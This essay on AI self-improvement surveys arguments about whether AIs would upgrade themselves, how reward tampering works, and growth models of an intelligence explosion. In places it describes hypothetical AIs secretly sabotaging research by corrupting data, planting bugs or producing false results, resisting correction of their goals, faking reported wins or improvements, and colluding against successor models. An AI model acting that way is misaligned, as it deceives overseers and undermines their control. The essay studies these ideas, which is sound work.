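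These figures assume that twice as many wins are twice as good. The computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, points out that in some branches of AI a goal is something a system either achieves or doesn't, such as making enough paper clips rather than as many as possible. A system that already had a 99 per cent chance of making enough could gain at most one percentage point from any upgrade, so it should refuse one with more than a 1 per cent risk of changing its goal. Almost any goal therefore gives a system some reason to improve itself, though perhaps a very weak one.

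### Salib's argument

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that caution would usually win. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, which the legal affairs site Lawfare published and the Institute for Law & AI later reposted, starts from the standard case that advanced AI endangers people. In that case, a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. Whatever the goal, the system would have reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down. And alignment, which here means getting a system to share its maker's goals, is hard. Salib applies the same reasoning to an AI that is thinking of improving itself:

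1. The AI would have reason to fear the improved version, which might have different goals and more power to pursue them.
2. It would probably recognise this danger before it knew how to align the improved version with its own goals.
3. If AIs individually wanted to avoid self-improvement, they could hold out against it together.

He concludes that self-improvement is "somewhat unlikely" even once it becomes possible.

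An AI may not avoid the danger by copying its goal into the new version. Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips. If only the clips it makes itself count toward its goal, a copy with the same kind of goal would compete with it for the world's steel. Even if both versions are scored by the same function, training may still lead them to value different things. In an experiment that Salib cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. It had learned to value keys, which had only been correlated with the reward during training.

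In the same way, the paper clip AI might have learned to value bending metal, while its successor learned to value casting it. The successor would make more clips, but the first AI would regard it as a failure. The AI also could not simply copy what it had learned to value, because nobody knows how to identify those goals in its weights. Salib thinks the problem is the same whether the AI trains a successor or retrains itself.

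Salib supports his claim that the AI would recognise the danger in time by considering the order in which three abilities might emerge: recognising the risk, improving itself and aligning the result. In three of the six possible orders, the AI improves itself as far as it can without pausing, and in each of these it solves alignment before it can recognise the risk. Salib finds this implausible, because people generally have to understand a danger before they can remove it. He expects recognition to come first, then self-improvement, then alignment, because most people can follow the argument that AI is risky, few can advance the technology, and nobody has solved alignment. AI progress would therefore level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

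The ranking is plausible, but an AI can understand an argument without acting on it. Salib reports that GPT-4 could readily explain the danger one AI poses to another. Its successors now do a large share of the work of building new models.

Salib argues that AIs could resist collectively because they would have advantages that rival companies lack. They might show one another their code to prove their intentions, or predict one another's choices because they were exact copies, and there might be very few of them at first. Because people would still be building new systems, he suggests that AIs might secretly obstruct this work by corrupting data, planting bugs or producing false results. He thinks this sabotage might save humanity from superintelligence, but developers would already have lost control of an AI that could do it undetected.

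### Replies to Salib

An AI might solve alignment sooner than Salib expects. It could make copies of itself, change them in different ways and compare the results, which human researchers can't do with their own minds. Salib answers that if alignment were that easy, people would probably solve it too, and the world would be safer than he assumes. However, this answer treats alignment as one problem with one solution. An AI that can pass its own goals to a successor has solved the problem for itself, but its goals may still be bad for people. A simple goal might also be easier to preserve than complicated human values. Caution could then hold back AIs with human values, which are the ones people would most like to see improve.

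Dennis notes that no agent has a perfect model of the world, so an AI that would never knowingly change its goal could still do so by accident. It might also reason carelessly, taking shortcuts because working out the best action can take too long.

Even a careful AI might decide that waiting is too risky. In the earlier example, the system accepted a risk of up to 50 per cent in return for doubling what it could achieve. Suppose it also expects a 50 per cent chance that a rival with no regard for its goal will replace it, and that upgrading would remove this threat. Staying the same is then worth half as much, so it should accept a risk of up to 75 per cent. Salib observes that companies tend to retire old models when better ones arrive, and counts this as a reason for AIs to obstruct research, but it is equally a reason for them to upgrade themselves quickly. Turchin (2018), in *Levels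 of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, expects young AIs that need power quickly to attempt radical redesigns, and many of them to fail.

Small edits are probably the biggest near-term problem for Salib's argument. Turchin distinguishes gradual changes, such as adding hardware or writing new subprograms, from changes to an AI's architecture, goals or central algorithm, which are much less safe for the AI. Salib grants that better hardware carries relatively little risk, but says an AI might need to build a chip factory to get it, which people would notice. He adds that a mind running much faster might develop different priorities. Neither point gives an AI much reason to avoid editing its scaffold, which leaves the weights unchanged and is easy to undo.

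An AI could still lose its goal over a long series of such edits. Turchin points out that once an error has entered the final goal, the AI has no reason to correct it, because it now judges by the new goal. To prevent this, the old version would have to keep the power to shut down the new one until it had finished checking it. That gets harder as the gap in ability between the two versions grows, but the AI could still improve a good deal before having to take the risks that concern Salib.

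Another reply is that an AI may not care about its own survival. An AI that cared only about the number of paper clips in the world would not object to being replaced by a better machine, though a successor with different goals would still be a threat. Salib thinks that trained systems will instead tend to have goals about their own activities, because training rewards them for what they do and not for what happens elsewhere.

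Goals that end with the task are a more serious problem for his argument. An agent that aims only to finish today's assignment has no stake in what a future model does, so it has no reason to refuse an assignment to improve that model. It has little reason to improve itself unless asked, which weakens Omohundro's argument too.

### Rewriting the reward

A system could also stop improving itself because it found an easier way to meet its goal. Omohundro describes a chess robot that counts its wins in an internal register. If its goal is to maximise that number, it can stop playing and increase the number directly. He compares this to a well-known experiment in which rats ignored food and pressed a lever to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres.

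In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out mathematically which agents would have reason to change their goals. In their example, an AI that plays chess by typing its moves discovers a bug that lets it type a command to reset its utility function. It can now give itself the maximum score whatever happens. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future.

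Suppose it has 100 games left to play. If it keeps its goal, it expects to win 60. If it rewrites its goal so that every game counts as a win, it will stop trying and win only 5. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, which would value these options differently:

| Agent | How it judges the future | Keep the goal | Rewrite the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will then have | 60 | 100 | Rewrite |
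| Ignorant | By its present goal, without seeing that the edit will change how it plays | 60 | 60 | Either |
| Realistic | By its present goal, allowing for how the edited version will play | 60 | 5 | Keep |

By its own standards, the hedonistic agent is right to give itself full marks for ever. Everitt and colleagues value a plan by adding up the scores for all future moments, with each moment counting for less than the one before. If each counts for 90 per cent as much as the last and the top score is 1, no plan can be worth more than 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. An agent that gives itself full marks for ever gets 10, so no other plan can beat it. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself and might damage itself by accident.

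If the realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every version it turns itself into will provably choose actions that are just as good by the original goal. Adopting a version that would do worse after some possible observation would lower the expected score, so the agent doesn't adopt it. The version it does adopt therefore also chooses optimally, and the same reasoning applies to that version's next decision.

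The proof assumes that the agent knows what each edit would do and already acts optimally, so it has little to gain from an upgrade except perhaps speed. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the conflict that Salib and Omohundro describe, in which a fallible system could improve a great deal but can't be sure how the changes would affect its goal.

A realistic agent with a badly written original goal would resist its designers' attempts to correct the goal. An agent that was supposed to learn its goal from people might change itself so that it no longer learns. It might even stop exploring, or trying actions just to find out what they do, because exploration usually lowers its expected score. It could then remain stuck with a mistaken picture of the world, which would be another way to stall.

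The theorem covers only changes to the agent itself, so a realistic agent might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened. Omohundro proposes defining the goal by what should happen in the world instead of by the number in a register. That is good advice for a designer who writes the goal by hand, but it is hard to apply to a neural network, whose goals come from training.

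It is unclear whether trained systems would behave like hedonistic agents. Everitt and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, can give it an incentive to behave this way. But Salib argues that training may leave a system valuing the activities that earned the reward rather than the reward itself. Developers also discard systems that openly cheat early in training, though they would miss well-hidden cheating.

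A system that rewrote its reward might stay active. Turchin expects it to halt, but Everitt and colleagues think that in the worst case it would act only to survive and keep receiving its false rewards, and would be hard to stop. If its score had no upper limit, it might also try to get more memory to store a larger number. Some such systems would therefore keep improving themselves, for reasons unrelated to the work their designers intended.

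### Whether an AI might revise its final goals

The argument so far has assumed that a rational system keeps its final goal, the one its other aims serve, unless something goes wrong. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig disputes this in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020). He calls an agent fully autonomous if it can choose its own final goal, and he argues that a general AI might well do so as it comes to understand the world better.

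People seem to change their deepest aims, as when someone gives up a political cause to devote herself to her family. According to Totschnig, the usual answer is that evolution left people with competing motives and no truly final goal, whereas engineers could build an AI with a single clear one. He thinks this is partly right, but he argues that a system's goals can't be separated from its beliefs.

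A system may have to reinterpret its goal when its circumstances or its understanding of the world change. An AI that set out to make as many paper clips as possible would have to decide whether a bent wire still counts as a paper clip after it has used up all the paper and all the people who might use one. Technical definitions don't settle such questions for good, because they depend on theories that may turn out to be wrong. A chemist told today to collect phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed was released in burning, would have to decide what, if anything, to do instead.

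The other reason, Totschnig argues, is that an AI with a general understanding of the world would know that goals get their authority from values. It would therefore ask whether its goal was justified, and drop it if not. He concludes that people needn't fear an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, but also can't hope to keep a superhuman AI under control by choosing its goal well.

The standard reply is that understanding a value doesn't make a system adopt it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) traces this idea to David Hume, who held that reason serves the passions and can't produce them. An AI might know that people consider its goal pointless, much as a historian can understand a duelling code without feeling bound by it. The AI would drop the goal for lack of justification only if it already cared about justification, and Totschnig doesn't show that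 every general intelligence would care.

Totschnig's point about meaning is harder to dismiss. Defenders of fixed goals accept that an AI would have to learn what an instruction such as "serve humanity" means, and that its interpretation might surprise people. They can insist that the goal stays the same in name, but this is little comfort if the behaviour changes completely. Dennis suggests a fixed goal could allow much of the flexibility Totschnig wants. A system whose highest goal was to serve humanity might maximise paper clip production for a while, decide there were enough, and move on to something else.

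Even if an AI revised its final goals, they might not become kinder. According to *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an article on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, turning completely alien goals into ones compatible with human flourishing may be about as hard as building an aligned AI from scratch.

Totschnig's view also affects Salib's argument. If an AI expected to understand its goal better after an upgrade, it might welcome some changes to that goal as corrections. It would still have to tell a correction from damage, but it would no longer have a reason to refuse every upgrade that might change what it wants.

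### When a company decides

People may order improvements to an AI regardless of what it would prefer. Salib acknowledges this and compares AI development to an arms race, in which companies carry on because they expect their competitors to. Progress since he wrote doesn't test his prediction of a plateau, because companies have directed that progress.

Self-improvement may not need an AI with long-term goals. Everitt, Lea and Hutter report the engineer Eric Drexler's view that AI tools could take over more and more of AI research until the whole process was superhumanly intelligent, without any part of it planning to achieve a goal. They also report the worry that companies would be strongly tempted to give such tools broader abilities, and that a collection of tools might behave like an agent even if no single tool did.

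A company can also retrain a model without its agreement. Improvement can continue as long as the company wants a better model and can pay for the work. An AI's reluctance to change itself therefore slows improvement much less than Salib's title implies. The drive to improve that Omohundro described also matters less than it seemed to in 2008, since commercial competition can take its place.

The AI's motives matter more as it does more of the work. If it regarded its successor as a threat, it could slow the project by planting bugs or hiding promising results. If it cared mainly about its score, it might report improvements that hadn't happened. If it was content to be replaced by a system that shared its goals, it might work quickly and well while training those goals into the new model. This last case would be the hardest to notice, because the successor would pass its capability tests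 and the company would have no delay to investigate.

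## How returns, bottlenecks and development time set the speed

Suppose a system can recognise a better version of itself, and it or its developers want that version built. The speed of improvement depends on how much each gain helps with the next, how long each round takes, and what else the work requires. Chalmers assumed in his proportionality thesis that design ability keeps pace with intelligence, while Thorstad expected diminishing returns to dominate. Economists have since expressed this disagreement in equations, and researchers can measure some of the terms, though not yet very well.

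### The standard growth equation

Most recent models start from, or lead to, one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is some measure of the AI's ability, dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and k sets the initial speed. The exponent r determines how the speed responds to A. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed. If r is 0.5, doubling A raises the speed by only 41 per cent, and if r is 2, it quadruples the speed.

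The consequences are easiest to see in the time that A takes to double. Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes a year:

- If r is below 1, the doublings get slower. With r = 0.5, the second takes about 1.4 years and the third takes two.
- If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes a year, which is ordinary exponential growth.
- If r is above 1, the doublings get faster. With r = 2, the second takes six months and the third takes three. Infinitely many doublings fit into two years, at which point A becomes infinite. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

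Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI to reach infinity, but the curve might still fit events well for a while, just as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish until the food runs low.

To find r, modellers need an account of how research works. They usually borrow one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its basic productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they repeat some of one another's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate a given team can achieve by 24 per cent.

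With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − β, so growth always slows. An industry can maintain a steady rate of progress only by hiring more people.

The outcome can change when AI does the research. Let A stand for efficiency, meaning how much research work an AI does with a given amount of computing power. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers that a company can run on the same chips. If C is the company's fixed stock of computing power, research labour is L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation multiplies A^λ by A^(1−β), which gives:

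r = 1 + λ − β

Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, because the extra labour from each improvement then more than makes up for the next one being harder to find.

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, take 5.8 years, and the equation reaches infinity after 7.7 years. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last, so ten doublings take about 20 years. In both cases AI does all the research and each improvement helps to produce the next, but progress accelerates only in the first.

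Ord points out that this model describes a "labour explosion", in which a company gains more and more researchers of the same quality, rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### What the history of research suggests

Researchers have trouble measuring λ and β separately, but they can estimate λ divided by β. During steady growth, this ratio equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. In the two cases above, it is 1.5 and 0.75. Many authors also call this ratio r, which makes their figures easy to confuse with the exponent, so "returns to research" is a clearer name.

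The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find is a 2020 study of several industries by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study's finding that the same rate of progress in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has required substantially more labour over time.

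This finding doesn't rule out acceleration, because output may have grown much faster than effort. In computer chips, the eighteenfold rise in research effort that Thorstad cited is a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same years. Returns to research were therefore about 5, even though chips are a standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Transistors don't do chip research by themselves, so progress in chips didn't explode. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the supply of researchers, the equation would have predicted rapid acceleration.

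AI might provide that missing link. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective computing power grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after just over a year. But part of that growth comes from buying chips, so better software alone would take longer to achieve the same increase.

For AI software, Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI does the research. Davidson and Thomas Houlden, Ege Erdil and colleagues, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have also made estimates. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares these with a new one:

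| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | AI software | Not given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

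Most of the central estimates of returns are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The main difficulty is measuring efficiency. Tadepalli assumes that AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold, which gives returns just above 1. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly efficiency gains from 1.5-fold to tenfold. With the same growth in staff, the lowest estimate would give returns of about 0.5 and the highest about 2.7.

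The estimates also come from years when companies were buying far more chips. If some of the progress came from those chips, an estimate that counts only staff as the input overstates how productive the staff were.

Chan and colleagues calculate that if returns stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, with no other bottleneck, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

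### How long each round takes

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain instantly made the next one easier. Real AI systems improve in steps, because someone has to design, train and test a model before it can help build another. In August 2026 Ord showed that improving in steps changes which kinds of growth are possible.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a simple model in 1985. Suppose the researchers who make computers faster are themselves AIs running on those computers. The first doubling of speed takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point the speed would have doubled infinitely many times.

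Solomonoff's loop reaches infinity because its generation time, the length of one round, shrinks towards zero. Ord proves that growth without limit in finite time always requires generation time to shrink fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. If the rounds lasted one year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, they would also shrink towards zero, but too slowly. A thousand rounds would take about 7.5 years and a million about 14.4, and the total would keep rising without limit.

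The size of each gain matters much less than how quickly the rounds shorten. If they shorten fast enough, adding the same small amount each round reaches infinity in a finite time. No finite gain per round, however large, can do that if the rounds never get shorter than some minimum.

For example, suppose an AI starts at level 1 and each round adds the square of its current level. If a round takes a year, it reaches 2, then 6, 42, 1,806, more than 3 million, and more than 10 trillion in the sixth year. The level grows far faster than exponentially but is finite on every date. The continuous version, dA/dt = A², starts from the same level and reaches infinity after one year.

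Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. In continuous equations, this happens only in a narrow set of cases. One is dA/dt = A log A, which might apply if researchers became more productive in proportion to the logarithm of their number. Ord argues that in a model with separate rounds, strong feedback normally produces such growth.

He thinks generation time will probably reach a minimum. An AI can rewrite its scaffold in seconds, but if the model underneath stays the same, the useful changes will soon run out. Chan and colleagues say that training a new model can take three months or more. Developers could shorten the loop by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, or by finding ways to reach a given level of capability with less training. It is unclear how far either method could go.

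Ord suggests that an intelligence explosion might go through these phases, starting from zero:

0. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially.
1. AI takes over more of the work and generation time falls towards machine speed. Growth is faster than exponential.
2. Generation time stops falling. Automated research continues at a high but steady exponential rate.
3. Capability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

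To see how the middle phases might go, suppose each round makes an AI 20 per cent more capable. The first round takes a year, and each one after that takes 10 per cent less time than the last. If rounds could keep getting shorter without limit, the AI would complete infinitely many in ten years. If no round could take less than a month, rounds would shrink to that length after about nine years, when the AI would be nearly 80 times as capable as at the start. From then on, its capability would grow about ninefold a year.

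A floor on generation time therefore offers little reassurance about safety. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. He also warns against reading too much into short-term trends. Monthly growth that rose from 10 per cent to 20, then 30, and kept rising by the same amount would never reach a singularity, though many people would expect one. He suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

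### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues tried in mid-2026 to work out whether the feedback was already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in staff or computing power. Their condition multiplies the strengths of three links:

1. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient. They assume that each doubling of effort brings one doubling of efficiency, since both seem to have roughly tripled each year.
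2. More efficient algorithms make models more capable. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A doubling of efficiency is worth about 4.5 points.
3. More capable models add to research effort. This is the link they know least about.

Progress accelerates if the product is greater than 1. If research effort doubles, efficiency doubles too, which adds about 4.5 points of capability. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort again, so each point must raise research productivity by roughly 15 per cent.

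One estimate is that engineers' productivity has risen by about 9 per cent for each point that models' scores have risen. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, when AI gave engineers little clear benefit. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and the estimate comes from spreading that gain over the 16 points, with each point's gain compounding on the last.

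The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from the staff's own impressions and engineering is only part of research. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have taken a gain of about tenfold. If the threshold is about right, acceleration was probably not yet self-sustaining.

However, the threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on the assumption that returns to research are exactly 1. If they were 1.89, the highest central value in the table above, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. That estimate is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit from each extra point is increasing.

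Two of them work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In a note published by METR (2026), they called the calibration "very loose" and described it as a first draft. They couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Narrow gains and temporary spurts

Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of model development than with others, which could make growth speed up temporarily and then slow down.

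Suppose building a model takes two equally expensive steps, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls only by about half, from 100 to 50.5. Making the same step another 100 times cheaper would save almost nothing. Anyone measuring only that step would see rapid progress, but overall progress would stall unless AI also began to improve the other step.

Some parts of the work also have limited room for improvement. If the code that runs a model's calculations already uses half of a chip's capacity, no programmer, human or AI, can make it more than twice as efficient. AI will probably help most where it can check results with little computation, as when it makes a model run faster. A new architecture is harder to judge because its advantages may appear only after a large training run.

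A lasting acceleration could still be narrow, since the feedback loop only needs AI to get better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. But the gains could also spread. A narrow system used only to raise benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field.

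### Research tasks that still need people

Tadepalli objects that the standard equation treats any researcher as replaceable by enough weaker ones. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It would also mistakenly treat a million copies of a mediocre AI as equivalent to one excellent AI.

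Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency from capability, which here means the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Both have to improve quickly for progress to keep accelerating:

- Efficiency alone runs into the tasks that only people can do. Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of the work, and nothing can substitute for the other 10 per cent. Even with unlimited AI labour, research speeds up at most tenfold, once all the people have moved to the remaining tasks.
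- Capability alone spreads the same AI labour over more tasks. If efficiency never improves, a fixed stock of chips supports a fixed number of AI researchers, and they can't keep up as ideas get harder to find.

To estimate the growth in capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. If long tasks follow the same statistical pattern as the 96 tasks behind the estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. This gives returns of 3.45 for capability, compared with 1.07 for efficiency, and both must be above 1.

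Across 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent. Tadepalli warns that the data are too poor to treat this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion. A firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80 per cent of the simulations. If so, progress is more likely to stall because AI labour doesn't multiply fast enough than because people have to do some of the tasks.

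That conclusion depends heavily on task length being a good guide to difficulty. Some short tasks may be hard to automate, such as deciding which of ten promising ideas deserves a month of work. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, two participants said that producing ideas was easy and that the difficulty was telling good ones from bad. If AI improves slowly at this, the time horizon could keep doubling while people still have to do the tasks that matter most.

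### The dispute over computing power

The simulations also leave out the computing power that researchers need for experiments and training. Many sceptics consider a shortage of computing power the main obstacle. A company could have a million AI researchers with excellent ideas and still lack the chips to test them.

Whether this would stop an acceleration depends on how easily labour can replace computing power. The two are substitutes if clever researchers can get by with fewer experiments, and complements if every idea needs its own large experiment, in which case extra researchers soon have nothing to do. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for evidence in the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

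They measured how the companies' ratio of computing power to staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. In their basic model, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so if researchers became 10 per cent more expensive relative to computing power, a company would use about 28 per cent more computing power per researcher. An elasticity above 1 means that computing power and researchers are substitutes, so in this model a shortage of computing power wouldn't prevent an explosion. Progress would accelerate if λ exceeded β, as before.

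Whitfill and Wu's second model assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest models. It gave an elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour of about zero, which makes the two perfect complements. An explosion would then be possible only if ideas got easier to find as technology advanced. Whitfill and Wu consider it implausible that ideas get easier to find, because progress would then have exploded even with a constant number of human researchers.

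The data can't settle which model is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training every year. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second model's result. That model also adjusts for training compute, so nearly the same quantity appears on both sides of the equation. Its close fit to the data is therefore weak evidence that it is correct.

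One reply to the bottleneck argument is that researchers can test ideas on small models and predict how those ideas will work on large ones. If a test needs only a thousandth of the computing power, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. Chan and colleagues note that predictions from very small models already work in some cases, and that further research might improve them. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed saving doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion, since it only raises the number of experiments at the start. To escape the bottleneck, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn more from each experiment.

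More efficient algorithms let experiments use less computing power, but they also make the leading models effectively larger. Each gain in efficiency therefore lets a company run more experiments if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability, but not if the experiments require models nearly as advanced as the latest one.

Even if computing power and labour are complements, research could speed up a great deal before it runs short of chips. Suppose the two start out equally important and AI labour becomes unlimited. If the elasticity of substitution between them is zero, research effort doesn't rise at all. At 0.5 it can double, and at 0.8 it can rise sixteenfold. Computing power is a bottleneck in all three cases, but a sixteenfold rise would be enough to cause most of the dangers people fear from an intelligence explosion.

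A shortage of chips could limit training as well as experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms have helped large models more than small ones, so new algorithms might help less if companies stopped adding chips. But companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models, in which case they would look for different ones if they couldn't add chips.

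Computing power came up as a limit in 11 of the interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Some participants saw it as an engineering problem that further investment would solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment in which companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

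Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. A shortage would affect AI research less than most fields, because an agent can change a program, run it and learn from the result.

Over several years, a company can also use its revenue to buy more chips and data, which would ease the shortages and create another, slower feedback loop.

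### The reproduction number

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, the mathematician Mikhail Burtsev proposed a "recursive reproduction number" to describe whether improvements build on one another. It resembles the number epidemiologists use for how many people each patient infects on average. The effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and die away if it is below 1.

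The reproduction number is the research productivity that an improvement feeds back, divided by the productivity lost because further progress has become harder. Suppose a better model could raise research productivity by 30 per cent, but only 60 per cent of this benefit reaches the next model after testing, approval and training, leaving a gain of 18 per cent. If the same improvement makes further progress 12 per cent harder, the reproduction number is 18 divided by 12, or 1.5.

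In the standard growth equation, this is the same as dividing λ by β. The two earlier cases therefore have reproduction numbers of 1.5 and 0.75. Burtsev's model adds several things to this simpler ratio.

Fast progress is not evidence of a high reproduction number, because a company that hires more staff may improve its models faster without changing how much each improvement helps with the next. Conversely, a company whose reproduction number has just risen above 1 may notice nothing unusual for some time.

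The length of the development cycle also limits the speed. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a cycle of six months, the effects of an improvement can grow by at most 50% every six months, however quickly the researchers work. The company can go faster only by shortening the cycle or raising the reproduction number.

Several companies can also cross the threshold together when none would alone. Suppose each of three companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work, and gains another 0.2 from each of the other two through published research, shared software and staff who change jobs. The combined number is 1.1, so improvements grow as they circulate, which a regulator who examined each company separately would miss.

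Burtsev also ran scenarios with different strengths of feedback. Without any feedback from AI, the model took 72 years to go from human-level AI to superintelligence. Weak feedback, with a reproduction number that stayed below 1, cut this to about 53 years without ever becoming self-amplifying. The strongest feedback cut it to less than six months. He chose the strengths to show different patterns, and there is no data yet to establish which is realistic, so these figures aren't forecasts.

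In every scenario where the number rose above 1, it later fell back below 1 because the remaining improvements became too hard to find. Burtsev expects this to happen within any one approach to building AI. A new architecture or training method could open up easier improvements, push the number above 1 again and start another burst of progress.

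## What self-rewriting programs have done in experiments

For more than forty years, researchers have been building programs that change their own methods. The first famous one eventually stopped finding improvements, much as Burtsev's model predicts.

### EURISKO

In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat finished AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics by modifying concepts it already had. It used a large set of heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose promising topics and rate the results. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that AM seemed to bring "the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep", but no generation of automated mathematicians followed. AM could invent new concepts but not powerful new heuristics, so it had little to guide it in fields that its original rules didn't fit.

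Lenat built EURISKO to try to remove that limit. As he described in *EURISKO* (1983), the program could explore heuristics like any other subject, so it could change its own heuristics and create new ones. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, which rose when the heuristic led to something useful.

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction game in which players design fleets of warships. EURISKO ran simulated battles between designs overnight, and Lenat went through the results in the mornings and threw out the bad ideas. Its fleets won the American championship in 1981 and, after the organisers changed the rules, in 1982. Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit. EURISKO had no fixed benchmark for comparing successive versions, so its rate of improvement is unknown.

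Lenat and Brown later explained in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* why inventing heuristics was so much harder than inventing mathematics. AM made small edits to concepts written in the programming language Lisp. Because Lisp is closely related to mathematics, editing a useful mathematical concept often produced another. For example, loosening a test of whether two lists are identical can give a test of whether they are the same length, which is close to the idea of number. Lisp is not closely related to heuristics, so the same kinds of edit to a good heuristic almost always produced a useless one.

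Lenat's remedy was a new language that divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots, so that small edits were meaningful again. This let EURISKO make progress, but a person had to design the language. Lenat concluded that programs like EURISKO had too little knowledge to keep learning, and in 1984 he turned to Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand.

### Rewriting the scaffold around a fixed model

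A language model can propose edits that make sense, which removes much of EURISKO's difficulty. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program, called an improver, that takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the highest-scoring one. They then gave the improver its own code to improve.

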